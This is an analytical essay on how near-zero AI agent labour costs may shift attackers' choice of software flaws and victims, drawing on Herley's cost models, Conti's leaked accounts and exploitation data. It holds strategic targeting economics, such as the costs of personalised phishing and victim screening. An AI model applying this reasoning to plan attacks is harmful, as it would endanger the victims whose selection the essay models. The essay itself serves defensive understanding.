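# How near-zero attacker labour costs change which vulnerabilities get exploited

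## How a software flaw becomes an attack, and what each step costs

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in its configuration, that an attacker could use. When its finder makes it public, the flaw normally gets a number and an entry, known as a CVE, in a shared catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. On 13 November 2026, the security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 CVEs published since January (Cornelißen 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). By another tally, 48,150 were published in all of 2025.

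Only about 1.4% of the year's flaws show evidence of real attacks. Microsoft's monthly batch of fixes for September 2026 carried 975 advisories, and attackers had used three of the flaws, according to figures from Cisco's research unit Talos, reported in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026). October's batch carried 1,415, with one in use. The rate is low partly because of how flaws are counted. For example, the Linux project gained the right to issue CVE numbers in February 2024 and then gave them to thousands of bug fixes, as the research group Epoch AI (2026) points out. But even if half the catalogue were removed, the rate would still be under 3%.

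One leading explanation for what holds attackers back is that an attack takes skilled work, and most of the systems it could reach would not earn enough to pay for that work. AI agents, programs built on language models that carry out long tasks by themselves, now do part of that work very cheaply. *Mako* (2026) reports a cost of under $5 for each test website its agent broke into. If the price of labour was what held attackers back, its collapse should change which flaws they exploit. The size of that change depends on the other costs of an attack.

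### From discovery to money

CVE-2026-1731 is a flaw in software from BeyondTrust, a company that sells remote-access tools to businesses. A news story based on the work of Google's threat researchers (Greig, 2026, *Google*) gives enough of the flaw's history to follow it from one step to the next.

An AI agent belonging to Hacktron AI, an outside firm, found the flaw on its own. Finding a flaw does not by itself harm anyone. What happens next depends on whether the finder tells the software's maker, sells the knowledge or keeps it secret. In this case the flaw became public, a step called disclosure. The maker fixes the flaw by releasing a patch, a corrected version that each customer then has to install.

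A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before a patch exists, while an n-day is one they exploit after disclosure, on systems whose owners have not yet patched. The attacks Google saw on the BeyondTrust flaw were n-day attacks. A patch protects whoever installs it, but it also gives everyone else a strong hint about where the flaw was. Google's researchers think attackers may now be using language models to study patches and announcements for such hints, because that is easier than finding new flaws.

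An attacker with a hint still needs an exploit, meaning code or a procedure that makes the vulnerability do what the attacker wants. Attackers can write one or buy one. For *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation*, Allodi (2017) spent about six months building a credible false identity to get into a Russian criminal market, then studied its 2010–2017 trade. Exploits for infecting large numbers of users sold for between $150 and $8,000. Some sellers rented out kits of several exploits for a week or a month, which cut the buyer's cost drastically. More expensive exploits were less likely to appear in attacks at scale. These prices are old and come from a single market, so they are better evidence of how the trade works than of what an exploit costs today.

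An attacker who has an exploit searches for exposed systems, which are machines that run the vulnerable version and are reachable over the internet, and then breaks into them. Google saw one group of attackers using the BeyondTrust flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more within seven days. Between them, these groups gained more privileges on the machines they had entered, copied data out and installed more malicious programs, including cryptominers, which use the victim's hardware to earn cryptocurrency for the attacker.

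A cryptominer is about the simplest form of monetisation, the step that turns access into money. The usual alternatives are extortion, theft, fraud and reselling access to other criminals. Herley argues in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that this step is much harder than outsiders assume, and his best example is the stolen bank password. Banks reverse fraudulent transfers once they notice them, so the thief needs a money mule, who accepts the reversible transfer and sends the money on irreversibly. Each mule can be used only once or twice, so thieves run short of mules long before they run short of passwords. Herley mentions ransomware, in which attackers encrypt a victim's files and demand payment for the key, only in passing. It has since become an industry, and it doesn't need mules because the victims themselves send the money, in cryptocurrency.

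Once somebody records evidence of real attacks, the CVE becomes a known exploited vulnerability, or KEV. The lists that matter most here are kept by VulnCheck and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which added the BeyondTrust flaw in February 2026. *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 newly exploited flaws against vulnerable machines it runs to detect attacks, and that CISA had listed only 12 of them. Two of the flaws VulnCheck watched were in LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications. Intruders used them to steal login details and install cryptominers, and neither was on CISA's list. A flaw may be missing from a list because nobody attacks it or because nobody was looking for attacks on it.

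### Who pays for what, and how often

An attacker pays some of these costs, the fixed costs, only once, and others, the marginal costs, again for each further target. Writing an exploit is the standard example of a fixed cost. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that taking a program apart, building the exploit and checking that it works cost about the same however many people use the program, so attackers concentrate on widely deployed systems.

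If a campaign has a fixed cost F and a marginal cost c for each target, attacking N targets costs F + cN, or F/N + c per target. At $8,000, the highest price that Allodi found, an exploit adds 80 cents per target to a campaign against 10,000 targets. With only 20 targets, it adds $400 each, so attacking a victim worth $300 would lose money.

The table below sorts the costs by step and kind. It is simplified, since real attackers buy some steps from others and skip some entirely. Rented servers and kits count as fixed costs because the monthly charge doesn't depend on the number of victims.

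| Step | Labour | Computing | Infrastructure and purchases | Risk of arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaw | Fixed; nil if someone else discloses it | Fixed | Fixed: a copy of the software to study | Slight: lawful researchers do the same work |
| Getting an exploit | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed: purchase price or rent | Some, from dealing with criminal sellers |
| Searching for exposed systems | Mostly fixed, once a script does the work | Marginal, tiny | Fixed: servers | Slight, though wide searches attract notice |
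| Breaking in | Marginal where networks differ | Marginal, small | Fixed: servers, malware | Marginal: any victim may call the police |
| Monetisation | Marginal: bargaining, sorting stolen data, moving money | Marginal, small | Marginal: partners' shares, mules, laundering fees | Marginal and probably highest: payments leave traces |

Labour was the largest expense of the ransomware group Conti, whose internal chats a Ukrainian researcher leaked in February 2022. *Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023) matched the Bitcoin addresses in those chats to actual payments and found $31.2 million of expenses. Salaries took $21.9 million, and another $5.4 million went to addresses that received both salaries and refunds for expenses. A further $3.8 million was only refunds, for tools and services. Wages therefore made up between 70% and 87% of what the group spent.

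Labour appears to account for nearly all the cost in those figures, but the salaries paid for much more than exploits. One Conti manager's monthly budget listed 16 reverse engineers, people who work out how a program functions from its finished code, at a total of $23,347. His main team of 52 cost $97,447. Conti also paid people to keep servers running, test its malware against antivirus products and recruit staff, some of whom did not know what their employer did. Gray and colleagues describe most of the work as mundane upkeep and judge the managers who ran payroll and approved expenses to be the group's most important members. An AI agent that only writes exploits replaces a few of these people, far fewer than one that can administer servers and answer victims' emails.

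The accounts also have gaps that matter for the argument. Affiliates, outside partners who used Conti's malware, did much of the breaking in and kept most of each ransom. Their share never passed through the payroll. For an affiliate, Conti's cut (most often 20%) was a marginal cost of every successful extortion. Cheaper labour would lower that cost only if it let affiliates do without Conti or negotiate a smaller cut. The accounts also leave out the risk of arrest. In May 2022 the US State Department offered $10 million for information on the group's members. In February 2023 the United States and Britain sanctioned seven named people whose aliases appear in the chats.

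"Near-zero labour cost" thus describes only the labour column of the table. When an agent takes over a task, a computing cost of a few dollars replaces the labour cost. Infrastructure costs and the risk of arrest stay roughly the same, and both may even rise if the attacker becomes more active. Long before there were AI agents, Herley wrote that an automated script may deliver victims very cheaply, but "the setup and infrastructure are not free".

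The effect of cheaper labour depends on which cells in the labour column fall. Cheaper exploit-writing lowers F, which matters most for programs with few users, because the cost is spread over fewer targets. Cheaper break-ins and negotiations lower c, which makes it worthwhile to attack victims who have little to steal, whatever software they run. If an agent were good only at writing exploits, a small dentist's practice would be about as safe as before, provided its software was already popular enough to have attracted exploits.

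### Crowds of victims, or a single one

These cost calculations assume an attacker who wants a profit. A mass attacker goes after many targets of modest value and can skip any that cost too much to break into. An intelligence service that wants a particular ministry's email cannot switch targets, and its gain cannot be measured in money and compared with the cost. It has only one target over which to spread the price of an exploit, but will often pay anyway. Herley limits his model to financially motivated attackers for much the same reason. Other attackers have often achieved their goal once they get in, and do not need to make money from the access.

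The two groups also buy exploits in different places. Trend Micro's *How State Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* describes separate markets that serve Chinese, Western and Russian state buyers. It argues that exploits for edge devices (firewalls, routers and other equipment that connects a network to the internet) are priced far too low for the strategic access they give. A mass criminal would value the same exploit by how many ransoms it could bring in.

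Attackers with chosen targets have been the main users of zero-days. Google's threat researchers tracked 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 and linked nine of them to financially motivated groups (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026, *Look What You Made Us Patch*). They attributed more to commercial surveillance vendors, which sell spying tools, than to traditional state espionage groups. Many of the 90 have no known user, so the true share used by financially motivated groups could be higher.

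The division between mass attackers and spies is not strict, and mass attackers sometimes use zero-days, which are more typical of spies. From August 2025, or perhaps July, an extortion group exploited a zero-day in Oracle's E-Business Suite, a package that companies use to run their operations, weeks before a patch existed. It later sent large numbers of emails to executives at many companies, threatening them over stolen data. Conversely, Charrier and colleagues saw Chinese espionage groups sharing exploits among themselves and using flaws on a mass scale. In May 2026 Google described the first zero-day exploit that it believes an attacker developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it in a wide-scale attack, which Google thinks it may have prevented by finding the exploit first. The economic models are still about mass attackers, so they predict little about an intelligence service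 that has already chosen its targets and has the budget to pursue them.

### Which flaws, which victims, how soon

People who ask whether AI is making attacks worse tend to run three questions together.

The fixed cost of developing an exploit affects which flaws attackers use, because it determines whether a flaw is worth exploiting at all. Lists of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV) show which flaws attackers use, and breakdowns by product show which kinds of software they are in. A third of the flaws that VulnCheck added to its list in the first half of 2026 were in content management systems, the software behind many websites.

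The same lists are nearly useless for studying which victims attackers choose, because a CVE is listed once whether it is used against ten organisations or ten thousand. If AI agents made break-ins and extortion much cheaper but didn't change which exploits attackers used, the number of victims could multiply while the share of CVEs exploited stayed the same. Anyone tracking only that share would miss the increase.

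The time to exploit is the interval between a flaw's publication and the first evidence that it has been exploited. It was four days in the BeyondTrust case, compared with a median of 80 days in VulnCheck's data for the first half of 2026. The interval depends on how long the work takes as well as what it costs, and it can shrink even if attackers exploit the same flaws against the same victims. Defenders would then have less time to install the patch.

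These questions get separate answers below, because the evidence for one can move while the others stay put.

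## Why most possible attacks never happened

In 2010 about two billion people used the internet, and most of them ignored most of the security advice they received. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) cites one survey in which 90% of people reused passwords across accounts, and another count in which 80% of users ran Flash, a browser add-on, without its latest patches. Yet the estimates it cites put the share of users who had an account hijacked at under 5% a year.

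Herley and his co-author, who both worked at Microsoft Research, explained the gap by what attacks cost, and Herley developed the explanation further in papers of his own. AI agents cast doubt on the premises that are claims about wages, but the other premises hold whatever labour costs.

### Too few attackers to go round

About 20% of people had used a pet's name or a significant date as a password, but far fewer than 20% were losing their accounts. This doesn't fit the way security engineers traditionally picture an attack, in which any neglected precaution leads to a break-in sooner or later. They picture one attacker facing one defender and trying until something works, so the defender is only as safe as the weakest link, the easiest way in. For example, a long password doesn't protect someone who will give it away over the phone.

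Herley points out that two billion users can't each have a persistent attacker of their own, because there are not enough attackers. Even if there were two million attackers, about a third of the number of software developers in the world when he wrote, each would have a thousand users to deal with. But some valuable targets may well have a persistent attacker.

This argument assumes that attackers are people, whose attention is scarce. Someone has to examine each target, notice its weaknesses and try something else when the first idea fails. AI agents do some of this work for the price of computing. At one hour per target (an invented figure), a thousand agents running day and night would get through nearly nine million targets a year. The argument from the number of attackers therefore depends heavily on labour being expensive.

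Florêncio and Herley replace the single pair with a crowd of attackers and a crowd of users. Each attacker picks a method and uses it on everyone within reach, because reaching a million people costs little more than reaching a thousand. Whether the method pays then depends on how much resistance it meets across the whole crowd, an arrangement known as a sum-of-effort defence. In slightly simplified notation, attacking N users pays if

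(1 − s) × (p₁G₁ + p₂G₂ + … + pₙGₙ) > C(N)

where p is the probability that a given user falls for the attack, G is what the attacker gains from that user, s is the chance that a bank or other service stops the fraud, and C(N) is the cost of attacking all N. Users who take more care lower their own p, and with it the total on the left. If the total drops below C(N), the method stops paying and attackers abandon it, so the careless escape along with the careful. People can be careless fairly safely, as long as they are careless in different ways.

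Florêncio and Herley argue that attackers don't look for each user's weakest link because C(1), the cost of working on a single user, is far larger than C(N)/N, the cost per user of a mass attack. When an attack has to be tailored to one person, C(1) is mostly somebody's time, so this gap depends almost entirely on labour being expensive. If agents bring C(1) down to a few dollars, anyone whose weakest link is worth more than that faces something close to the attacker in the old one-on-one model. Herley notes that the old model would apply to everyone if the cost were exactly zero. He thought it never was, and called the cost "the principal brake on attacker effort".

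### The dog's name

The main example in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* is a user with $100 in the bank and her dog's name as the password. An attacker doesn't know which users have done this and has to try everyone. Suppose that 1% of users choose their dog's name, that a script can find the dog's name online for 1% of users, and that it can find the bank username for 1%. Multiplying the three gives one open account per million users. Since the method either works on an account or doesn't, every attacker who tries it gets into the same accounts. If a hundred attackers compete for the same $100, each can expect $1 for every million users attacked, which is less than it would cost to collect the names of a million dogs.

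The percentages are assumptions, and multiplying them is only valid if the three facts are unrelated, which they may not be. Someone who posts about a dog every day may be more likely than average to put its name in a password. In the extreme case, where the same 1% of users met all three conditions, a million users would include 10,000 with vulnerable accounts, holding $1 million in total. The example explains the mechanism very well, but it is not evidence of how many accounts were at risk.

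Two of the three percentages are low because the attacker relies on a simple script instead of human labour to find the information. A person who read through someone's posts and photographs would succeed more often, but no thief could afford to pay people to do this for a million users. Suppose an AI agent could find the dog's name for half of all users and the bank username for half. The chance of getting in would rise to 1% × 50% × 50%, or 0.25%. Each user would then be worth 25 cents before any sharing with other attackers, compared with a hundredth of a cent using the script. The attack would still lose money if the agent cost 50 cents per user, but it would make money at 10 cents, at least until other attackers arrived.

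Florêncio and Herley apply the same reasoning to stolen passwords. A thief with a thousand Facebook passwords might hope that some of them also open bank accounts. If 1% of the owners reuse the password at their bank, and the thief can work out the bank username for 1%, the thousand passwords give a one-in-ten chance of getting into a single bank account. They say it is clearly impractical for the thief to read through a thousand accounts for hints, but that assumes human reading speed. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* predicts that agents will do this kind of reading, across documents, images and audio, and tailor their next steps to each victim.

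All these calculations are based on the assumption that attackers need to expect a profit, meaning that the money from successful attacks has to cover the cost of failed ones too. This assumption is about motive, so it doesn't depend on labour being expensive. An attacker who spends 50 cents per attempt and earns an average of 40 cents still goes broke, only more slowly than one who spends $30.

Under the formula, an attack can fail in several ways, and cheap labour affects them differently. Too few users may fall for it, or the average victim may have too little to take, but a lower cost can make such an attack worthwhile. Attackers may also have to share the loot with other attackers, and cheap labour probably makes this worse because it lowers costs for all of them. Fraud detection by banks doesn't depend on the attacker's labour costs. If a bank stops 99% of fraudulent transfers, the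 left side of the formula shrinks a hundredfold, and costs have to fall a hundredfold to make up for it.

An attack can also go unused because a cheaper one brings in the same money. Researchers found a way round the PIN check on European payment cards, but thieves had little use for it, since European shops also accepted American cards without that protection. Agents could change which attacks are cheapest, because they reduce the cost of labour-heavy attacks most. Florêncio and Herley mention hijacking a banking session in progress, which requires waiting until the customer logs in, and an agent can do that at very little cost to its owner.

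### Attacks that scale and attacks that don't

Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, sorts attacks by how their costs grow. An attack is scalable if doubling the number of targets adds very little to the cost, as with spam, worms and ordinary phishing (mass emails that trick people into giving up passwords). A non-scalable attack takes effort for each target, so doubling the targets doubles the cost. Examples include guessing a password from facts about its owner and spear phishing, in which the attacker writes an email for one recipient. Herley considers scalable attacks a minority of attack types, although they are the ones everybody sees.

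Herley compares mass attacks with individually targeted ones using a spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. If the campaign just broke even, it also cost $2,800. For the same money, an attacker who spends an hour of minimum-wage effort on each target reaches 386 people, and has to earn roughly 900,000 times as much per person approached to match the spammer. A better success rate can't make up that difference. In an experiment Herley cites, personalised phishing emails fooled 72% of recipients, only 4.5 times the 16% fooled by generic ones.

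The rest has to come from richer victims, which is possible only if value is concentrated and visible. Careful choice would gain the attacker nothing if everyone had the same amount to steal, or if a few people had far more but nobody could tell who they were. Herley told the conference where he presented the paper that "non-scalable attacks have to be selective attacks," according to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* (2010).

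Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* puts the share of Americans with above-average wealth at under 2%, which looks too low. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-Crime Surveys*, by Florêncio and Herley, reports that the richest 1% and the poorest 90% of the US population each control about a third of the wealth. The 9% in between must then hold the remaining third, or nearly four times the average per person, so the share above average is probably several times Herley's figure. His conclusion still holds, because attacking the great majority of people would not be worth an hour of anyone's time.

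The price of labour doesn't affect how concentrated wealth is, but it partly determines how visible that wealth is to attackers. An agent can read public records and company accounts for far less than a researcher would charge. However, attackers can't always take the wealth they can see. Herley notes that everyone knows who the richest people in the world are, yet attacking them is not a sure way to get rich.

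The cost per target is the premise that most clearly depends on labour. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) also makes this connection, explaining that attackers had to spread their attacks widely and could not customise them because that took too much human effort. But cheap agents do not make a non-scalable attack scalable, at least by Herley's definition, because each target still needs its own computing and the cost still doubles when the number of targets does. At 50 cents a target, $2,800 buys 5,600 attempts, compared with 386 for the human attacker and 350 million for the spammer. An attacker with agents still needs victims worth much more than the average recipient of spam, but they can be worth about one-fifteenth as much as before.

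Herley also considered adding some personal detail to mass emails. He calculated that this would pay for the spam campaign only if it added less than $0.00002 to the cost of each email. AI is still too expensive for that campaign. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) puts the cost of generating one tailored email at between $0.002 and $0.004, at least a hundred times Herley's limit. But the campaign earned exceptionally little, less than a thousandth of a cent per email. If personalising still multiplies the success rate by 4.5, it pays for any campaign whose generic emails earn more than about a tenth of a cent each. For those campaigns, Hetzel, Nemes and Müller-Quade (2026) are right to say in *Attack Once, Compromise All?* that Herley's conclusion "might no longer hold true" now that AI can do the personalising.

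Attackers can also turn some labour from a marginal cost into a fixed cost. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) estimates that building an automated spear-phishing tool takes 260 hours, or $16,120 at an engineer's wage. After that cost, the tool earned more than human experts when there were at least about 5,000 targets, which puts the development cost at about $3.20 per target. Coding agents can now do some of the development work, so the threshold is probably lower today.

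### What one attempt is worth

A viable target is one that the attacker can breach and that would yield more than the attack costs. The density is the share of viable targets in the population that the attacker tries. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, asks when it pays to attack everyone in a population without picking and choosing. If d is the density, c the cost of one attempt and G the gain from a viable target before subtracting that cost, then a share d of attempts earns G − c and the rest lose c. The average attempt brings in d(G − c) − (1 − d)c, which simplifies to dG − c. The test is therefore:

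attack if d × G > c

Herley's version looks different because he subtracts the attempt's cost from the gain, but it is equivalent. He notes that at a density of 1%, the net gain has to be 99 times the cost.

Suppose a viable target yields $200, and each attempt costs $30 in labour for a person or $0.50 in computing for an agent. These numbers are all invented.

| Density | Value of one attempt | Result at $30 of human effort | Result at $0.50 of agent time |
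|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2.00 | Loses $28.00 | Earns $1.50 |
| 0.01% | $0.02 | Loses $29.98 | Loses $0.48 |

An attack breaks even when 15% of targets are viable if a human does the work, and when 0.25% are viable if an agent does it. Cheap labour changes the decision only between those two densities, because attacks above 15% were already profitable with human labour and attacks below 0.25% lose money even with an agent. At a density of 0.01%, a viable target would have to yield more than $5,000 for the agent to be worth running.

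The example leaves out the fixed cost. At a profit of $1.50 per attempt, an attacker would need more than 5,300 targets to recover the cost of an $8,000 exploit. The example also uses the same density for the agent and the person, which assumes they are equally good at breaking in. If the agent succeeded against only a quarter of the targets that a person could breach, its density would be 0.25% and the profit would disappear.

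However, the density of viable targets can rise when costs fall. A victim who would yield $20 is not worth attacking if the attack costs $30, but is if it costs 50 cents. Cheap labour therefore adds viable targets, but the new ones yield less, so the average gain falls.

When an attacker can try repeatedly, it also matters what a density of 1% means. It could mean that one target in a hundred is weak, in which case trying the other 99 again is useless, or that each attempt has a one-in-a-hundred chance against any target. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) observes that today's mass attacks on a given target typically all succeed or all fail, and discusses what would happen if each attempt were different. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance, a hundred attempts on one target would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. They would cost at most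 $50 at the agent's price and $3,000 at the human one, so against a target worth $200, the agent's owner would make a good profit on average. This is the weakest-link attacker again, now able to afford repeated attempts on the same target. Real attempts will fall somewhere between complete repetition and complete independence, and there is no general figure for where.

*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) uses nearly the same test, in which an attack is profitable when its chance of success exceeds its cost divided by the value of the target. For simplicity, the paper assumes that the attacker gains everything the victim loses. Florêncio and Herley allow the gain to be much smaller than the loss. Stolen bank logins, for instance, reportedly sold for fractions of a penny per dollar in the account. Anyone who uses the victim's loss in the formula instead of the attacker's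 gain will expect far too many attacks.

### Telling the rare victim from the rest

When the test fails for a whole population, an attacker can still try to pick out the viable targets in it. Herley treats this as a classification problem, like screening for a disease. The attacker scores each target on what is visible from outside and attacks those above some threshold. The attacker can err by attacking targets that yield nothing or by passing over profitable ones. When viable targets are rare, the wasted attacks become the main expense. At a density of one in 10,000, an attacker who chose at random would pay for 9,999 failures per success.

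In one of Herley's examples, the attacker can tell a viable target from a non-viable one 90% of the time when shown one of each, and the net gain from a successful attack is nine times the cost of an attempt. When 10% of potential targets are viable, the attacker profits most by attacking about 82% of the viable ones. When only 1% are viable, that falls to 34%, because pursuing the rest would waste too many attempts on non-viable targets. A tenfold drop in the share of viable targets therefore reduces the number of victims 24-fold. The effect is much stronger when viable targets are very rare. With a net gain of 100 times the cost, going from one viable target in 100,000 to one in a million reduces the number of victims about a thousandfold.

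Viable targets would be just as rare if labour were cheaper, but the ratio of gain to cost would rise. In the example with a 1% density, if the cost of an attempt fell sixtyfold, say from $30 to $0.50, and nothing else changed, the share of viable targets worth attacking would rise from 34% to about 97% by Herley's formulas. The attacker would also go after more than half of the non-viable targets, because a wasted attempt would cost so little.

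Suppose one target in 10,000 is viable and a human attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts. The attacker then has to find a visible feature that is 500 times as common among viable targets as among the others. Mammograms fall far short of that. By the figures Herley cites, a positive result is about 14 times as common among women with cancer as among women without it. Clues also become less useful as viable targets become rarer. Herley writes that clues giving a 90% chance of finding a viable target at a density of 1% give a 0.09% chance at a density of one in 100,000. His approximation breaks down at probabilities as high as 90%, and the exact answer is about 0.9%, which is ten times his figure but still low enough to make the clues nearly useless.

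Attackers could learn better clues from past victims, but Herley thinks a really good classifier might need hundreds of them. Herley calls this a Catch-22 because the attacker has to find victims in order to learn how to find victims. Cheap labour solves this problem when the density of viable targets is moderate, but not when it is very low. With the invented numbers from the table, finding 100 viable targets at a density of 1% takes about 10,000 attempts. These would cost $300,000 in human labour and bring in $20,000. With agents they would cost $5,000, so the attacker would make money while learning. At a density of 0.01%, finding the same number of victims would take a million attempts and cost $500,000 even with agents.

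The scammers in the title of Herley's paper get their targets to sort themselves by gullibility. The sender of a "Nigerian prince" email offers a share of a fortune and then asks for fees in advance. On a website that collects such emails, 51% of them named Nigeria as the source of the money, even though the country is now closely associated with the scam. The emails cost almost nothing to send. Most of the scammer's time goes into long correspondence with the people who reply, most of whom eventually see through the story or refuse to pay. An absurd email puts off the sceptics before they reply, so the scammer spends time only on the most gullible.

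Herley argues that scammers write absurd emails to put off sceptics and save their own time, but he had no data on which emails earned money. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* suggests that the Nigerian emails may come from beginners who mostly fail, while a few people with better stories are more successful. AI agents offer a way to test Herley's explanation. If he is right, the stories should become more believable when agents handle the correspondence, because scammers will have less reason to put sceptics off.

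Differences in their weaknesses also protected the viable targets. If the targets fall into 20 equal groups, each open to a different attack, the attacker who could profitably attack 34% of them can profitably attack only about 2%, even though no one has become more secure. This protection works only if the attacker has to run a separate campaign for each weakness, and human effort made each campaign expensive. An agent that tries all 20 attacks on each target faces one large group again. Computing costs would still become prohibitive with enough different weaknesses, but 20 attempts at 50 cents each cost $10, less than one attempt at $30.

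Cheap judgement could also make attackers more selective. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) contrasts ransomware worms, which encrypt nearly every machine they reach, with agents that could decide case by case whether a target is worth attacking. The number of attacks might then fall, but under Herley's model a better classifier would find more of the viable targets while wasting fewer attempts on the rest. Screening targets first makes sense when it costs much less than an attempt. At 50 cents an attempt, it may be simpler to attack without screening.

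### Attackers who don't do the sums, and harm that nobody reports

Florêncio and Herley's model leaves out intelligence services, as well as people who attack for revenge, fame or curiosity, so it is a poor guide to the worst that could happen. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) makes this point about technology that many financial firms share. Criminals prefer poorly defended targets at the edge of the system, while a state that wants to cause disruption may attack the shared technology directly. A long record of mostly criminal attacks is therefore weak evidence about the danger of a systemic attack.

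Even attackers who want money may misjudge how much they can make. In the "Optimism does not pay" section of *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley imagines an attacker who overestimates the density of viable targets tenfold and the ratio of gain to cost fivefold, and who expects to tell viable targets from others 99% of the time but manages only 90%. The attacker's return is nearly 7,000 times smaller than expected. People who make such mistakes launch attacks that a profit model rules out, and those attacks still harm victims. The models describe the attacks that remain after attackers who lose money have gone out of business.

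Attackers with unprofitable plans gave up quickly when every attempt was expensive. Herley considers an attacker with $10,000 who spends $20 on each attempt and succeeds once in a thousand. The money pays for 500 attempts, and there is about a 60% chance that none of them succeeds. At 50 cents per attempt, the same $10,000 pays for 20,000 attempts and, on average, 20 victims. An attacker with an unprofitable plan could continue for much longer, and do much more damage, before giving up. So when labour is cheap, there may be more unprofitable attacks than the per-attempt test suggests.

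The most basic objection is that the missing attacks may have happened but gone unnoticed or unreported. Florêncio and Herley try to explain why so few people come to harm, but the evidence that few do comes largely from surveys. People can report only what they notice, and Florêncio and Herley themselves say that users who lose an account or money can rarely find out what happened. Companies may notice attacks and not disclose them. In *A Quant Looks at the Future*, Geer discusses a survey in which the rate of unauthorised computer use seemed to be falling slightly, and warns that the fall is real only if the respondents were as willing to disclose incidents as before.

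Surveys of monetary losses, by contrast, tend to overestimate. A loss can't be less than zero but has no upper limit, so a few exaggerated answers push the total up. According to *Sex, Lies and Cyber-Crime Surveys*, one claimed loss of $50,000 in a survey of 1,000 people adds $10 billion to the estimate for the whole population. In the US Federal Trade Commission's 2006 survey of identity theft, including two answers that the analysts had thrown out would have tripled the total.

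Under-reporting is the bigger worry for counts of victims, which Florêncio and Herley start from, but it would have to be enormous for the weakest-link view to hold. If 90% of people reuse passwords and fewer than 5% have an account hijacked each year, surveys would have to miss at least 17 of every 18 victims before reuse looked as dangerous as that view implies. The gap between exposure and harm is probably real for harm that people notice, such as an emptied bank account. It is much less certain when victims lose little. The owner of a computer that secretly sends spam or mines cryptocurrency may never report it, so attackers could do much more of this before surveys of victims detected it.

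## Why attackers used few of the flaws open to them

The density test explains why attackers left most people alone, but not why they kept using the same few flaws against the people they did attack. *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) cites research from the early 2010s that found mass attacks on web users relied on roughly 100 of the approximately 50,000 flaws listed in vulnerability databases. Security standards at the time called for fixing every severe flaw, on the theory that attackers would eventually exploit any flaw they could.

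Allodi and his co-authors explain the gap by the fixed cost of each new exploit. Their work-averse attacker keeps using an old exploit until a new one would repay its cost. Mass attackers seldom write their own exploits and mostly buy or rent them from a shared pool. Attackers with similar aims should therefore switch at about the same time, when the old exploit no longer works on enough machines, so the model can represent them all as a single attacker.

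### When to switch

The attacker in the model first pays to develop one or more exploits, then earns money from every machine that still has the flaws. Owners install patches and antivirus updates, so the number of these machines shrinks at a steady percentage rate. The attacker can pay again at any time for another exploit, which adds machines that the old ones couldn't reach. In slightly simplified notation, Allodi and colleagues put the best time to do so at

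T* = (1/δ) × log( C/r − (δ/(λ + δ)) × Δθ × N )

where

- T* is the time of the switch, counted from the start of the first campaign;
- C is the cost of developing the new exploit, given the exploits the attacker already has;
- r is the average revenue per machine in a unit of time, such as a year;
- N is the number of target machines;
- Δθ is the share of those machines that the new exploit would newly bring within reach;
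- λ is the rate at which patches and other defences close machines to the attacker;
- δ is the discount rate, which measures how much the attacker prefers money now to money later;
- log is the natural logarithm.

The formula is derived from what the attacker gains by delaying the expense a little longer. That gain shrinks with time, and the attacker switches when it has fallen to what a single machine earns. The attacker switches later if the exploit is more expensive, and earlier if there are more new machines or each brings in more revenue. The formula applies only if the expression in brackets is at least 1.

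The researchers draw three main predictions from it. Attackers should use only one exploit per software version, because exploiting a second flaw in that version would reach no new machines. They should prefer low-complexity flaws, whose exploits don't depend on conditions outside the attacker's control, because those exploits cost less to develop. And they should wait at least 100 days before adopting a new exploit, a rough figure based on discount rates of 1% to 20% and an assumption that costs and revenues are of similar size.

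### Two million pairs of attacks

Researchers can't watch attackers make these decisions, so Allodi and colleagues studied the attacks that computers received. Their records came from the security company Symantec and covered more than a million Windows machines for up to three years each. They extracted the data in July 2013, so the results predate AI agents by a decade.

The analysis uses pairs of attacks on the same machine, some days apart, where Symantec could link each attack to a particular CVE. The researchers grouped machines with similar histories into rows. One row, for example, covers 52 machines in the United States that received an attack on a flaw from 2003 and, 70 days later, an attack on a flaw from 2009. The "two million" in the paper's subtitle refers to these rows. There were only 1,573 distinct attack signatures, the patterns Symantec uses to recognise attacks.

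When both attacks were aimed at the same program, the pair could be one of three types, which the model expects in this order, from most to least common:

- both attacks use the same flaw;
- the attacks use different flaws, in different versions of the program;
- the attacks use different flaws in the same version.

Repeated use of the same flaw was the most common type for every kind of software. For browser plugins, which made up about 90% of the second attacks, the other two types also came in the predicted order. Office-type programs had no pairs with different flaws, so they can't be used to test the order of the other two types. Internet Explorer didn't follow the predicted order, but only because of one pair of flaws for which the second exploit took almost no work to write.

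For server software, pairs in the same version were about as common as pairs in different versions, and sometimes more common, though the differences were small enough to be chance. Only 2% to 3% of the attacks in the data were on server software. The prediction of one exploit per version therefore has little support for this software, which includes the content management systems common among VulnCheck's recent additions.

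The data record only the latest version that each flaw affects, so two flaws can count as affecting different versions even if many machines have both. This makes second exploits for the same machines look rarer than they were.

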